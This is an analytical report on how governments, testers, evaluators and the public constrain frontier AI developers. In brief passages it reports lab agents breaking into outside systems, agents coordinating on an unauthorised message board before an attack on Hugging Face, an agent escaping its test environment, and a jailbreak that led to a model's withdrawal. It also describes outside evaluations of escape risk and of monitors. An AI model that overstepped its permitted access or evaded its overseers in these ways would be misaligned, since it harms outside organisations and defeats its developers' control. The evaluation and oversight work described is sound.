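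Many critics objected mainly to how the government had acted. War on the Rocks blamed the lack of a trusted process for checking the claim about Fable and choosing a proportionate response. Anthropic itself had supported a power to block dangerous models. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that two days before the letter arrived, Dario Amodei had called for mandatory third-party tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He also wanted protection against political favouritism, a reasonable worry because Anthropic was already in court with the same administration over another dispute.

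### Inspection in Europe

The EU has a more orderly process but has not yet used its strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them in the EU, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A 3% fine equals about 11 days of revenue, or almost $2 billion for a company with annual revenue of $65 billion, roughly what Reuters reported for Anthropic in August. A long exclusion from the European market could cost much more, so the power to restrict access is probably the greater threat.

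The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents had broken into other organisations' systems (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). It asked about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor use of their models.

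According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the Commission found the companies' voluntary accounts inadequate. The Commission can make a simple request or issue a formal decision requiring an answer. As of mid-October, the public didn't know which it had used, and the Commission had not announced any breach or penalty.

It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach because it generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official's answer that the rules do apply once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

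If the lawyers are right, the Commission can examine a model on sale in Paris but has little authority over the tests run in California before its release. On the official's reading, the Commission gains authority when an agent escapes, but the damage may already have happened by then. Either interpretation would leave a serious gap, since OpenAI's worst known incident took place during an internal test.

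The EU's ban on "nudification" apps is much clearer. Since 2 December, nobody may sell or use AI systems in the EU that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Offenders face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The ban could take a harmful product off the market, but it does little to change how developers train frontier models. The amendments that introduced it also postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in July.

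### American laws and promises

Some American states have passed binding laws, although the penalties are small for a frontier developer. California's law requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety plan and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who report dangers. It doesn't let the state block a release, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a company with $65 billion in annual revenue takes in every eight minutes or so. The law can still matter, because employees, journalists and investors can hold a company to its published plan.

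New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers had to start registering in November, as WXXI News reported. A 2025 Illinois law restricts a particular use of AI by barring companies from offering it as a therapist, regardless of who trained the model. A state can pass such a rule without understanding how a frontier model works, but the rule does not limit which models developers can train.

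The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has also opened an industry-wide inquiry covering Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, one of its officials confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents. To change what they do, it would normally have to reach a settlement or win a case, which can take years.

The White House preferred a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories include all five developers with the most compute. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The White House was considering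 making them binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on the first deadlines. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each is also to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance by then.

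The committee is a small change for OpenAI and Anthropic, which each already have one that deals with safety. It would be a bigger change at Meta or SpaceX, but the founder of each company has enough votes to replace the directors on it. The companies will also choose their own auditors. Audits could still uncover problems that managers have missed, particularly if the auditors publish their findings. But the announced deadlines would not give an auditor or an official the power to stop a model.

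### Withholding chips

Chip controls affect developers much earlier than rules on finished models do. The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration went further with a rule that divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies would have had preferential access, countries under arms embargoes almost none, and all others would have faced limits on the computing power they could import. The rule also put the weights of the largest closed models under export control for the first time. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*).

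US controls on chip sales to China have also loosened. In April 2025 Washington told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. It reversed course in July. That December, Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. Yet in August 2026 Nvidia still assumed no data-centre sales to China in its revenue forecast, HotHardware reported. Chinese officials had urged companies in 2025 to avoid the H20, so Beijing evidently has some control over the trade too.

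The effect of the controls is hard to measure. A shortage of chips probably explains part of the seven-month average gap that Epoch AI found between the best Chinese and American models, although American companies also had more money and an earlier start. The controls have not stopped Chinese developers from getting close to the frontier with models such as Kimi K3, so they are unlikely to keep China far behind permanently. They may still be justified if a few extra months are valuable.

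A government could also use chips to control its own developers. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed allowing only companies that accept oversight to accumulate the chips needed for a frontier training run. These companies would first have to notify the government of a planned run, and later have to show that it was acceptably safe. Inspectors could audit the largest data centres for secret runs.

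Belfield notes that each type of equipment controlled by the main nuclear export group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Large data centres are also hard to hide. He acknowledges that the plan would work much less well if developers could build dangerous models with little compute or spread a training run across many small sites. The US government has used its hold over chips mainly against foreign developers and has not made American companies' access to them depend on this kind of oversight.

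### Governments as customers

Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon tried to use its buying power against Anthropic after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which Rozenshtein calls legally dubious. In June, Anthropic was still fighting the designation in court and, as far as the public record shows, had not changed its terms.

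A smaller company might have given in, but Anthropic had many other customers, and investors valued it at $965 billion in May. Its refusal limited what Claude did but not necessarily what the military could do, since the Pentagon could buy from Anthropic's competitors. The federal government could make Anthropic withdraw a model within hours but couldn't make it provide one on the military's terms. Ordering a company to stop is usually easier than making it cooperate, because cooperation requires continuing work from people who may object.

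### China and its own developers

Chinese developers need government approval much more often than American ones. Under rules introduced in 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public must generally pass a security assessment and register the service with the authorities. Rules on chatbots that imitate human companions followed in July 2026. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable their users' custom humanlike agents ahead of the rules. The government changed the products of two very large companies without having to punish either.

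It's less clear that Beijing restrains frontier capabilities. When British and American government testers examined Kimi K3 in July, they found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Moonshot was about to publish the model's weights. China's government may have considered the danger acceptable, or its rules may not have required a check for it. The government has strong reasons to help companies that can compete with American ones despite a shortage of chips. It could also decide not to let future models be released abroad, which would hurt foreign users who were counting on the next free release.

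### States without a frontier developer

Most governments have no frontier developer to give orders to. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI and produce all 50 of the top-ranked models, according to Center for a New American Security figures cited by Woodward and Rogoyski. Other countries mostly use these models through foreign cloud services. In June, an order to a San Francisco company caused businesses and public agencies in allied countries to lose Fable without warning.

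Countries without a frontier developer can refuse a product. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. OpenAI restored the service about a month later, after it added clearer privacy information, an age check and a way for people to object to their data being used for training. Italy won these changes because OpenAI wanted Italian customers and could easily meet the demands. It would presumably have had much less success asking OpenAI to abandon its next model. The EU can demand more than Italy alone because its market is larger.

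Some governments also control things that developers need, as the Netherlands does with lithography machines and Taiwan with chips. These countries could interrupt frontier AI for everyone, but doing so would greatly harm their own companies and their relations with Washington. They have little ability to influence a particular model.

Building a domestic frontier model is too expensive for nearly every country. The EU plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 processors each. Five would have about 500,000 in total, fewer than the 550,000 that Woodward and Rogoyski give for SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 alone. Europe would also have to import the chips. About 70% of the national AI projects in the Center for a New American Security's index have a foreign partner, usually an American one. The United Arab Emirates has invested around $148 billion since 2024, but it had to accept American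 export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China.

A cheaper option is to run existing models on computers within the country. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a government could buy enough capacity for its sensitive work for between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language would cost less than $10 million. No foreign government could switch off a copy the country already had, although that copy would gradually fall behind newer models.

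The British and American tests of Kimi K3 suggest that a country relying on it as a fallback would have a useful tool for routine defence but could be badly outmatched by an attacker with a better model. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times. In a test on 41 recent web browser flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, whereas the best closed models did so about 20 times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get all that capability.

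After the Fable order, France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. The lawyer Théodore Christakis replied that nobody should read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe (Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*). He is probably right about the motive, since Americans lost access too, but European users still lost the model, and their governments had no way to get it back.

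History suggests that some countries will pay to avoid a repeat of June's export ban. The United States once deliberately degraded civilian GPS signals, and after it stopped, it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, even though it had been allied with the United States for decades. Frontier AI is harder to duplicate because a rival has to spend more each year to keep up. American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which gives them a reason to resist export bans, but this did not prevent the one in June.

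### Unwilling or unable?

One could read this record as evidence that governments could overrule any developer but mostly choose not to. A single letter stopped Fable. There are few frontier developers, they own or rent enormous buildings, and they depend on chips that governments already restrict. American governments have also given up powers. When Belfield wrote in 2024, an executive order required companies to report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

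The opposing view is that governments have much less freedom than their legal powers suggest. They depend on the companies for expertise, and Anthropic has promised compute to the officials who test its models. Rozenshtein points out that a long ban on a leading model could shake confidence in the American AI industry, so the administration also wanted a quick settlement over Fable.

Lobbying is another possible constraint, although the best-known case is weak evidence for it. Trump was due to sign the June executive order on 21 May but refused a few hours beforehand, reportedly because Sacks had raised concerns. The lobbying firm BGR describes the eventual order as scaled back (*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). But Lennett (*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026) and Pompilio (*White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, 2026) found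 it nearly identical to the earlier draft. If they are right, the intervention delayed the order by 12 days but changed very little of its content.

The companies also lobby against one another. In July Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others publicly defended open-weight models while Washington considered restricting Chinese ones. OpenAI and Anthropic made the opposite case to officials the same week, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Such splits give a government more freedom to act, because it will have powerful allies whichever side it takes. Companies have much more influence when they agree, as they might if a law threatened to stop all of them from releasing models.

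Rivalry with China is probably a stronger constraint. In late September Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press. The same week, after he met Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with the Chinese government. Another exchange was planned by November, Axios reported. China's statement called the Super Intelligence Dialogue simply an AI dialogue. Such talks could help each side avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. Neither government announced a limit on training, so each still has to consider what the other's developers would do if its own slowed down.

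With the Fable order, Washington showed that it can overrule one developer, but it has not tried to hold back all of them at once. The order was easy to impose because it affected one company that was already out of favour, for less than three weeks, while Americans could switch to OpenAI or Google. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to do that, even for models with similar cyber capabilities. Holding back every developer would mean accepting damage to the economy and the risk that China would continue developing AI.

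## What outside researchers and the public have changed

People outside the companies and ministries have changed how developers train and test models, some of what chatbots do, and how easily a new data centre can connect to the Texas grid. They have had much less visible effect on whether or how fast companies train more capable models. The Fable 5 jailbreak led to a leading model's removal from the market, but that took a government order, and Amazon, whose researchers found the jailbreak, is not a typical outsider.

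### Methods, tests and warnings

Outsiders can most easily change what developers do by offering them something useful. After pre-training, developers used to collect people's comparisons of pairs of answers, train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and use reinforcement learning to raise the first model's score. In 2023 researchers at Stanford published direct preference optimisation, which skips the second model and adjusts the language model directly, making the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. Meta used this method for Llama 3. It could have used the older method instead, as OpenAI had for ChatGPT, so the Stanford team probably saved Meta time and money but didn't change what it could release.

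Academics also write many of the tests that developers use to compare their models. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*, from March 2024, highlights GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions released only the previous November. Claude 3 Opus got about half of the main subset right, while experts in each field get 60% to 80%. A popular test gives developers a target, and a test of science rewards different work from a test of honesty. But without GPQA, developers would presumably have found another hard exam.

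Public warnings have had less direct effect. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking developers to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and other well-known AI researchers signed it, as did Elon Musk, who founded xAI that same month. No major developer paused. That May, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis joined hundreds of scientists in signing a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but didn't commit them to any specific action.

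The scientists may have had more influence on governments. That November, Britain held a summit on the dangers of frontier AI and set up what is now the UK AI Security Institute. ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject, so ministers would probably have acted anyway, but the warnings may explain why they concentrated on extreme risks.

### Whether testing has altered a release

Independent testers now see some models before the public does. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. The UK AI Safety Institute had already tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release in November 2025, according to METR's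 *November 2025 progress report*. There is no public sign that the tests delayed either model.

Testers have changed safeguards, however. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the American institute had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and that it fixed them within one business day. British testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, some of which led to fixes. Without the testers, OpenAI's own staff or an attacker might have found the flaws later. The testers made the product safer but did not affect whether OpenAI sold it.

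Testers have less influence when the developer doesn't act on their findings, as when Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights despite the weak safeguards that British and American testers had found. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk that agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape their developers' control. Of the five developers with the most compute, only SpaceXAI didn't take part. The assessment period ended on 16 March, eight weeks before OpenAI's agents began using the unauthorised message board that preceded the attack on Hugging Face. The assessment didn't prevent the attack, but it may have led OpenAI to make other changes.

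This record probably understates what testers achieve, because a company that fixes a problem before launch has little reason to announce how bad the earlier version was. OpenAI's safety committee has requested two delays, and outside tests could have contributed to either one. Finding out would require comparing the company's release plan from before a test with what it did afterwards, but developers don't usually publish such plans.

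### Evaluators inside the companies

The embedded evaluators that Amodei and Altman promised in September should see much more than a tester who gets a finished model for a few weeks. Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what was removed.

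Other evaluators get less access than METR, which has the highest of three levels Anthropic is developing. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio has the lowest. It is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic's first named evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that already ran a joint business group with it. Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

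OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. A six-person team from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI checking four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests don't provoke such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect it in a model's reasoning. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi praises the choice of evaluators but argues that these terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

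The evaluators seem to have won better terms by bargaining. Reuters reported that both companies wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. A source later told Reuters that Anthropic had become more open in the talks, according to CNA. METR published its own conditions the day before Anthropic announced the agreement. METR's reputation gave it some leverage, because Anthropic would gain little credibility from an evaluator nobody trusted. But the companies made the original promise themselves, after the Hugging Face attack, and they still choose who evaluates them.

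It's also unclear how much six people can check. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, points out that large banks get teams of resident examiners. If Anthropic has about as many employees as OpenAI, it has roughly a thousand for each METR evaluator. A small team could still find a serious problem if it chose the right records to read. Apollo's project should run until about March 2027, so it's too early to know whether it will change a release.

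### What people tell pollsters

Few Americans trust AI companies to decide how the technology develops. YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over from its online panel in November and December 2025, weighting the results to match the population. Anthropic (2026), which commissioned the poll, reports that 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 19% for state and local government, 20% for the federal government, 20% for international bodies and 43% for independent experts. The national sampling error is 0.6 percentage points. Anthropic is itself an AI company, but the results don't obviously favor it, since AI companies ranked last.

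In the same poll, 71% said the government should be involved in developing and regulating AI, including 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans. Many people therefore want a role for an institution they don't trust much. The question is so broad that someone who wants subsidies for data centres and someone who wants to ban superintelligence could both answer yes. Of the particular areas people were asked about, privacy and child safety were the only ones where a majority wanted more than a minimal government role.

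Answers about slowing AI development depend heavily on how the pollster asks. When YouGov let respondents choose up to three ways to ensure that AI is developed in humanity's interest, 27% chose slowing development for safety, compared with 47% for making companies legally liable for harm and 44% for putting safety before growth. The other 73% didn't necessarily oppose a slowdown. They may have preferred other options, and someone who wants safety to come before growth might well accept a slower pace.

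A strong majority can also favor regulation without agreeing on what the government should do. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) cites a finding that nearly eight in ten Americans consider it urgent for the government to pursue AI regulation, but he adds that they agree little on what to do or whom to trust with it. A politician can share their sense of urgency and still choose a weak rule. Public concern preceded many state AI laws, but it is hard to tell how much voters influenced each law and how much campaigners or particular legislators did.

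### Courts and customers

A lawsuit can force a company to respond even when no politician is interested. Authors sued Anthropic for using their books, and in June 2025 a federal judge ruled that the company could train on books it had bought but could not keep a library of pirated ones. Anthropic settled that September for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, and agreed to destroy the pirated files. Without the case, the authors would almost certainly have got nothing. But Anthropic did not have to withdraw any model, and at its August 2026 revenue rate it would take in $1.5 billion in about eight days.

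Customers can get a quick response when a company can easily meet their request. OpenAI removed older models from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Users who liked GPT-4o complained, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. The complaints delayed the model's retirement until the following February but did not slow work on its successors.

Customers often push companies to develop AI faster. A business that switches to a better or cheaper model gives every developer a reason to release one. People who would like AI to develop more slowly may still buy the best assistant available, because one person's refusal wouldn't noticeably affect the industry. So sales figures are poor evidence that the public approves of the race.

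### Data centres and the Texas pause

Local people have more power over data centres, because developers need land, water and electricity in particular places. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a large data-centre project that residents had opposed, partly because of its water use. The opposition led the developer to pursue the project outside the city instead, with a cooling system that would use less water.

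On 3 August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators and ERCOT, which runs the state's main power grid, to audit every data centre seeking a connection before any more could proceed. *Texas Grid Audit Pauses New Data Center Approvals Across ERCOT* (Bavto, 2026) reports that applicants must disclose their public subsidies, electricity and water use, cooling methods, on-site generation, effects on the community and controlling owners. According to DLA Piper's *Texas data center directive pauses ERCOT grid-connection progress pending audit* (2026), regulators must refuse a connection to any project that fails to comply. ERCOT suspended notices it had planned to send to large electricity users on 7 August, Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reported.

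The order did not ban construction or restrict what anyone could train. Existing data centres could continue to operate, and projects in parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid followed a different process, as Bavto notes. A developer with enough connected capacity could continue as before, and one that needed more could look in another state. The pause was probably hardest on companies that had no site in Texas yet, so it may have slightly helped the established ones.

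Requests for new connections came to 474 gigawatts, according to Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). About 90% of that, or 427 gigawatts, was for data centres, more than 200 times the power OpenAI's data centres had at the end of 2025. Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Imposes New Audit Requirement for Data Center Projects* (2026) puts total requests at more than five times the grid's record demand. Texas could not have connected most of these projects soon, so the pause delayed far less construction than the amount of power under audit suggests.

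Voters may well have influenced Governor Abbott's decision to pause grid approvals for data centers. Webb (2026), in *Texas governor puts data center grid approvals on hold*, calls it a "striking reversal" by a governor who was up for re-election in November. Abbott's letter, quoted by Texas Standard, put Texans' "safety and quality of life" first and mentioned affordable energy and water. But the state already had technical reasons to act. A 2025 law required electricity users of 75 megawatts or more to disclose information and, in some cases, reduce their use. Without public pressure, Texas would probably still have screened the requests, but it might not have stopped all of them at once.

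Even a long pause in one state would affect frontier AI only if developers couldn't find power elsewhere. Several states acting together could limit developers by making compute scarcer and more expensive for everyone, although the people who imposed the pauses might care only about their electricity bills.

### Asking the public to write the rules

Anthropic and OpenAI have also asked members of the public how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had about 1,000 Americans draft a constitution, a list of principles used to train a model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the method and results. OpenAI compared people's preferences with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and described the work in *Collective alignment* (2025).

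| | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 1,002 American adults familiar with generative AI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the US, who could read English |
| What they did | Proposed principles and cast 38,252 votes on them | Ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained why |
| Agreement with the company's own rules | About half of the concepts | About 80% of the time |
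| Who made the final decisions | Researchers at both organisations | OpenAI's internal reviewers |
| What changed in the product | One principle added to Claude's constitution | Some changes to the Model Spec |
| Binding on the company | No | No |

The American participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements. They had to vote on at least 30 before adding their own. They submitted 1,127 statements, and moderators kept 275, removing duplicates, nonsense and anything they thought irrelevant or impossible to put into practice. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes some of these decisions as judgement calls. For example, moderators rejected a statement that AI should be restricted for people with a criminal record. It concerned who should have access to AI, while the constitution covered only a chatbot's answers.

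Polis sorted the participants into two groups with similar opinions. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying together the shares of the two groups that agreed with it. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed, the score was 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If 95% of one group agreed but only 30% of the other did, the score was 0.285. This method stops a large group from imposing its views on a small one, but it also removes the most contested questions. Participants disagreed about whether AI should put the common good before individual liberty, so neither position was included.

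The length of Anthropic's own constitution also determined how many of the public's ideas were included. Anthropic's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 too, which set the cut-off score at 0.723. They matched the length because they knew that training worked with a constitution of about that size.

Huang and colleagues trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions, one of which came from the public. The models scored almost the same on language and mathematics, and the one with the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine social categories tested. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. The public's rules therefore seem to have changed the model's behaviour without making it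 less capable, although the researchers did not directly measure how well either model followed its constitution.

The two models were for research, and very little of this work reached customers. Anthropic took one principle from the exercise for Claude 3, about being understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities, and left most of its existing principles as they had been in May 2023. It credits the new principle with reducing stereotype bias. Anthropic might never have added it without the exercise, so the participants did change a model that many people used. But they had no say in which of their ideas Anthropic took. Anthropic has since published a new constitution, which it treats as the final authority on how it wants Claude to behave.

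OpenAI's 80% agreement figure is weaker evidence of public support for its Model Spec than it seems. Participants ranked answers rather than voting on the Spec itself. OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to its interpretation of the Spec, and compared the two sets of rankings. If OpenAI compared answers in pairs, a model that guessed would agree with participants half the time. GPT-5 Thinking was also trained on human preference data, so it may have agreed with participants for reasons unrelated to the Spec. Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

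OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. It was less likely to change the Spec's higher-priority rules. Its reviewers had reason to hesitate, since people who judge one answer at a time can't easily see whether a permissive rule would allow large-scale political manipulation. But OpenAI did not check its final proposals with the participants, so they had no chance to say whether it had understood them.

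### Limits or consultation?

A critic who publishes as Obsolete calls such exercises little more than "market research", because companies decide whether and how to use the answers. The companies also use them to ask how AI should behave, but never whether anyone should build it. This is accurate for both exercises. Obsolete also quotes Amodei as saying that representative governments might one day have input into Claude's constitution, but that he wouldn't do this now because legislatures are so slow.

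Rose, who works at IBM and used to work at Meta, thinks public input can do more. He wants the public to set priorities and experts to put them into practice. He describes public anxiety as a commercial risk for companies and a political one for governments. He cites civic assemblies on AI in Snohomish and Utah, and Taiwan, where trust in government rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020 alongside digital consultation. Taiwan also got a new government in 2016 and handled the first year of Covid-19 well, so consultation may explain only part of the rise. People may also have come to trust the government more without gaining any power over it.

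The commercial risk Rose describes may lead a company to drop a plan because it expects a lawsuit, a boycott or a refused building permit, without anyone outside learning of the plan. Diffuse actors could therefore set real limits on developers even though they rarely win a public fight. The settlement with authors and the Texas pause give companies good reason to anticipate such opposition. But both concern things a company can pay for or do elsewhere, and both involved a court or a governor who could compel the company.

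The evidence suggests that companies consult people about the content of a model's rules without being bound by the answers. Communities and states have imposed limits on data centres, at least locally. There is too little evidence to tell whether outsiders have changed the pace of frontier training. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in its own safety tests, when regulators, staff and much of the public were already alarmed. Without outside scrutiny, its managers might have released the model, or they might still have shelved it. Records of their discussions could show which, but OpenAI has not published them.

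## Whether to persuade insiders or the wider public

Someone with limited time to change the course of AI can try to persuade people inside the companies, or voters and the politicians who answer to them. Insiders are usually the better audience for a change that one company can make and keep by itself, such as closer monitoring of its agents. Governments are the better audience for slowing the whole industry, although they may act too late.

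### The case for each audience

In the Brookings commentary, a venture capitalist calls technical staff society's "first line of defense and its last". An accomplished AI technologist had told him that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model, so a developer that lost its staff might not survive. He also expects staff to be easier to persuade than executives, because staff hear more criticism, have less pride at stake and care less about the share price. The last reason is weaker now that so many employees own valuable shares.

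Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give nearly the opposite advice in *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think a plan that needs Sam Altman's agreement is probably the wrong plan. They expect that if he tried to close OpenAI, the company and Microsoft would resist and might replace him, and that if OpenAI did close, a competitor would carry on. They want governments to halt the race to superintelligence worldwide without giving AI companies a veto, and to take advice from people who know how to make chips, build data centres and check on foreign countries.

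This argument is stronger against lobbying chief executives than against talking to their staff, whom Yudkowsky and Soares barely discuss. Staff could help a government impose a halt by telling officials what the companies are training. But if staff refuse to build a model, a competitor can replace it just as easily as if the chief executive had cancelled it.

### A rough calculation

A campaigner can compare the two audiences by multiplying four numbers for each: the number of people reached, the chance of changing each person's mind, the chance that a changed mind alters a decision, and the chance that rivals don't undo the result. The product is the expected number of lasting changes to decisions. All the numbers in this table are invented.

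| Goal | Audience | People reached | Changes their mind | Alters a decision | Rivals don't undo it | Expected lasting changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better monitoring of agents | Insiders | 200 | 10% | 2% | 90% | 0.36 |
| Better monitoring of agents | Legislators | 300 | 40% | 0.1% | 90% | 0.11 |
| A year's delay at the frontier | Insiders | 200 | 10% | 2% | 5% | 0.02 |
| A year's delay at the frontier | Legislators | 300 | 40% | 0.1% | 50% | 0.06 |

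In this example, the campaigner can convince either 20 insiders, who together alter 0.4 decisions on average, or 120 legislators, who together alter 0.12. If the goal is better monitoring, a careless rival doesn't cancel the benefit, so convincing insiders is about three times as effective. If the goal is a year's delay, rivals will probably overtake a company that stops alone. A law would bind every company in the country, though not those abroad, so convincing legislators is three times as effective.

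Only the last factor differs between the two goals, but it reverses the ranking. A delay would be harder to win than better monitoring. If that made a convinced person from any audience ten times less likely to change the decision, legislators would still be ahead by the same ratio.

The last factor will often decide real cases too, because the others partly cancel out. Legislators are easier to reach and convince, while each insider has more say over a particular model. But nobody knows the third factor well, and a tenfold error in estimating it could also reverse the ranking. The calculation treats people as acting separately, but 40 legislators may achieve nothing while a majority can pass a law, and employees have far more power when they threaten to leave together, as OpenAI's did in 2023.

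### Can anyone change insiders' minds?

There is little direct evidence about staff at frontier developers. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience, about two thirds of them academics. Of these, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 63% knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation.

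Field suggests that sceptics may be unfamiliar with the arguments rather than opposed to them, in which case explaining the arguments should help. But knowing about instrumental convergence was only weakly correlated with thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks (r = −0.23), and accounted for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Field also gave each participant one of four short texts, including an excerpt from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and a news article for comparison. None changed participants' views by a statistically significant amount.

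The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, since only 87 people, about 22 per text, got past the reading. A few minutes of reading is also a weak test of what months of conversation with a trusted colleague might do. Only about 18 participants worked in industry, and few of them may have worked at a frontier developer.

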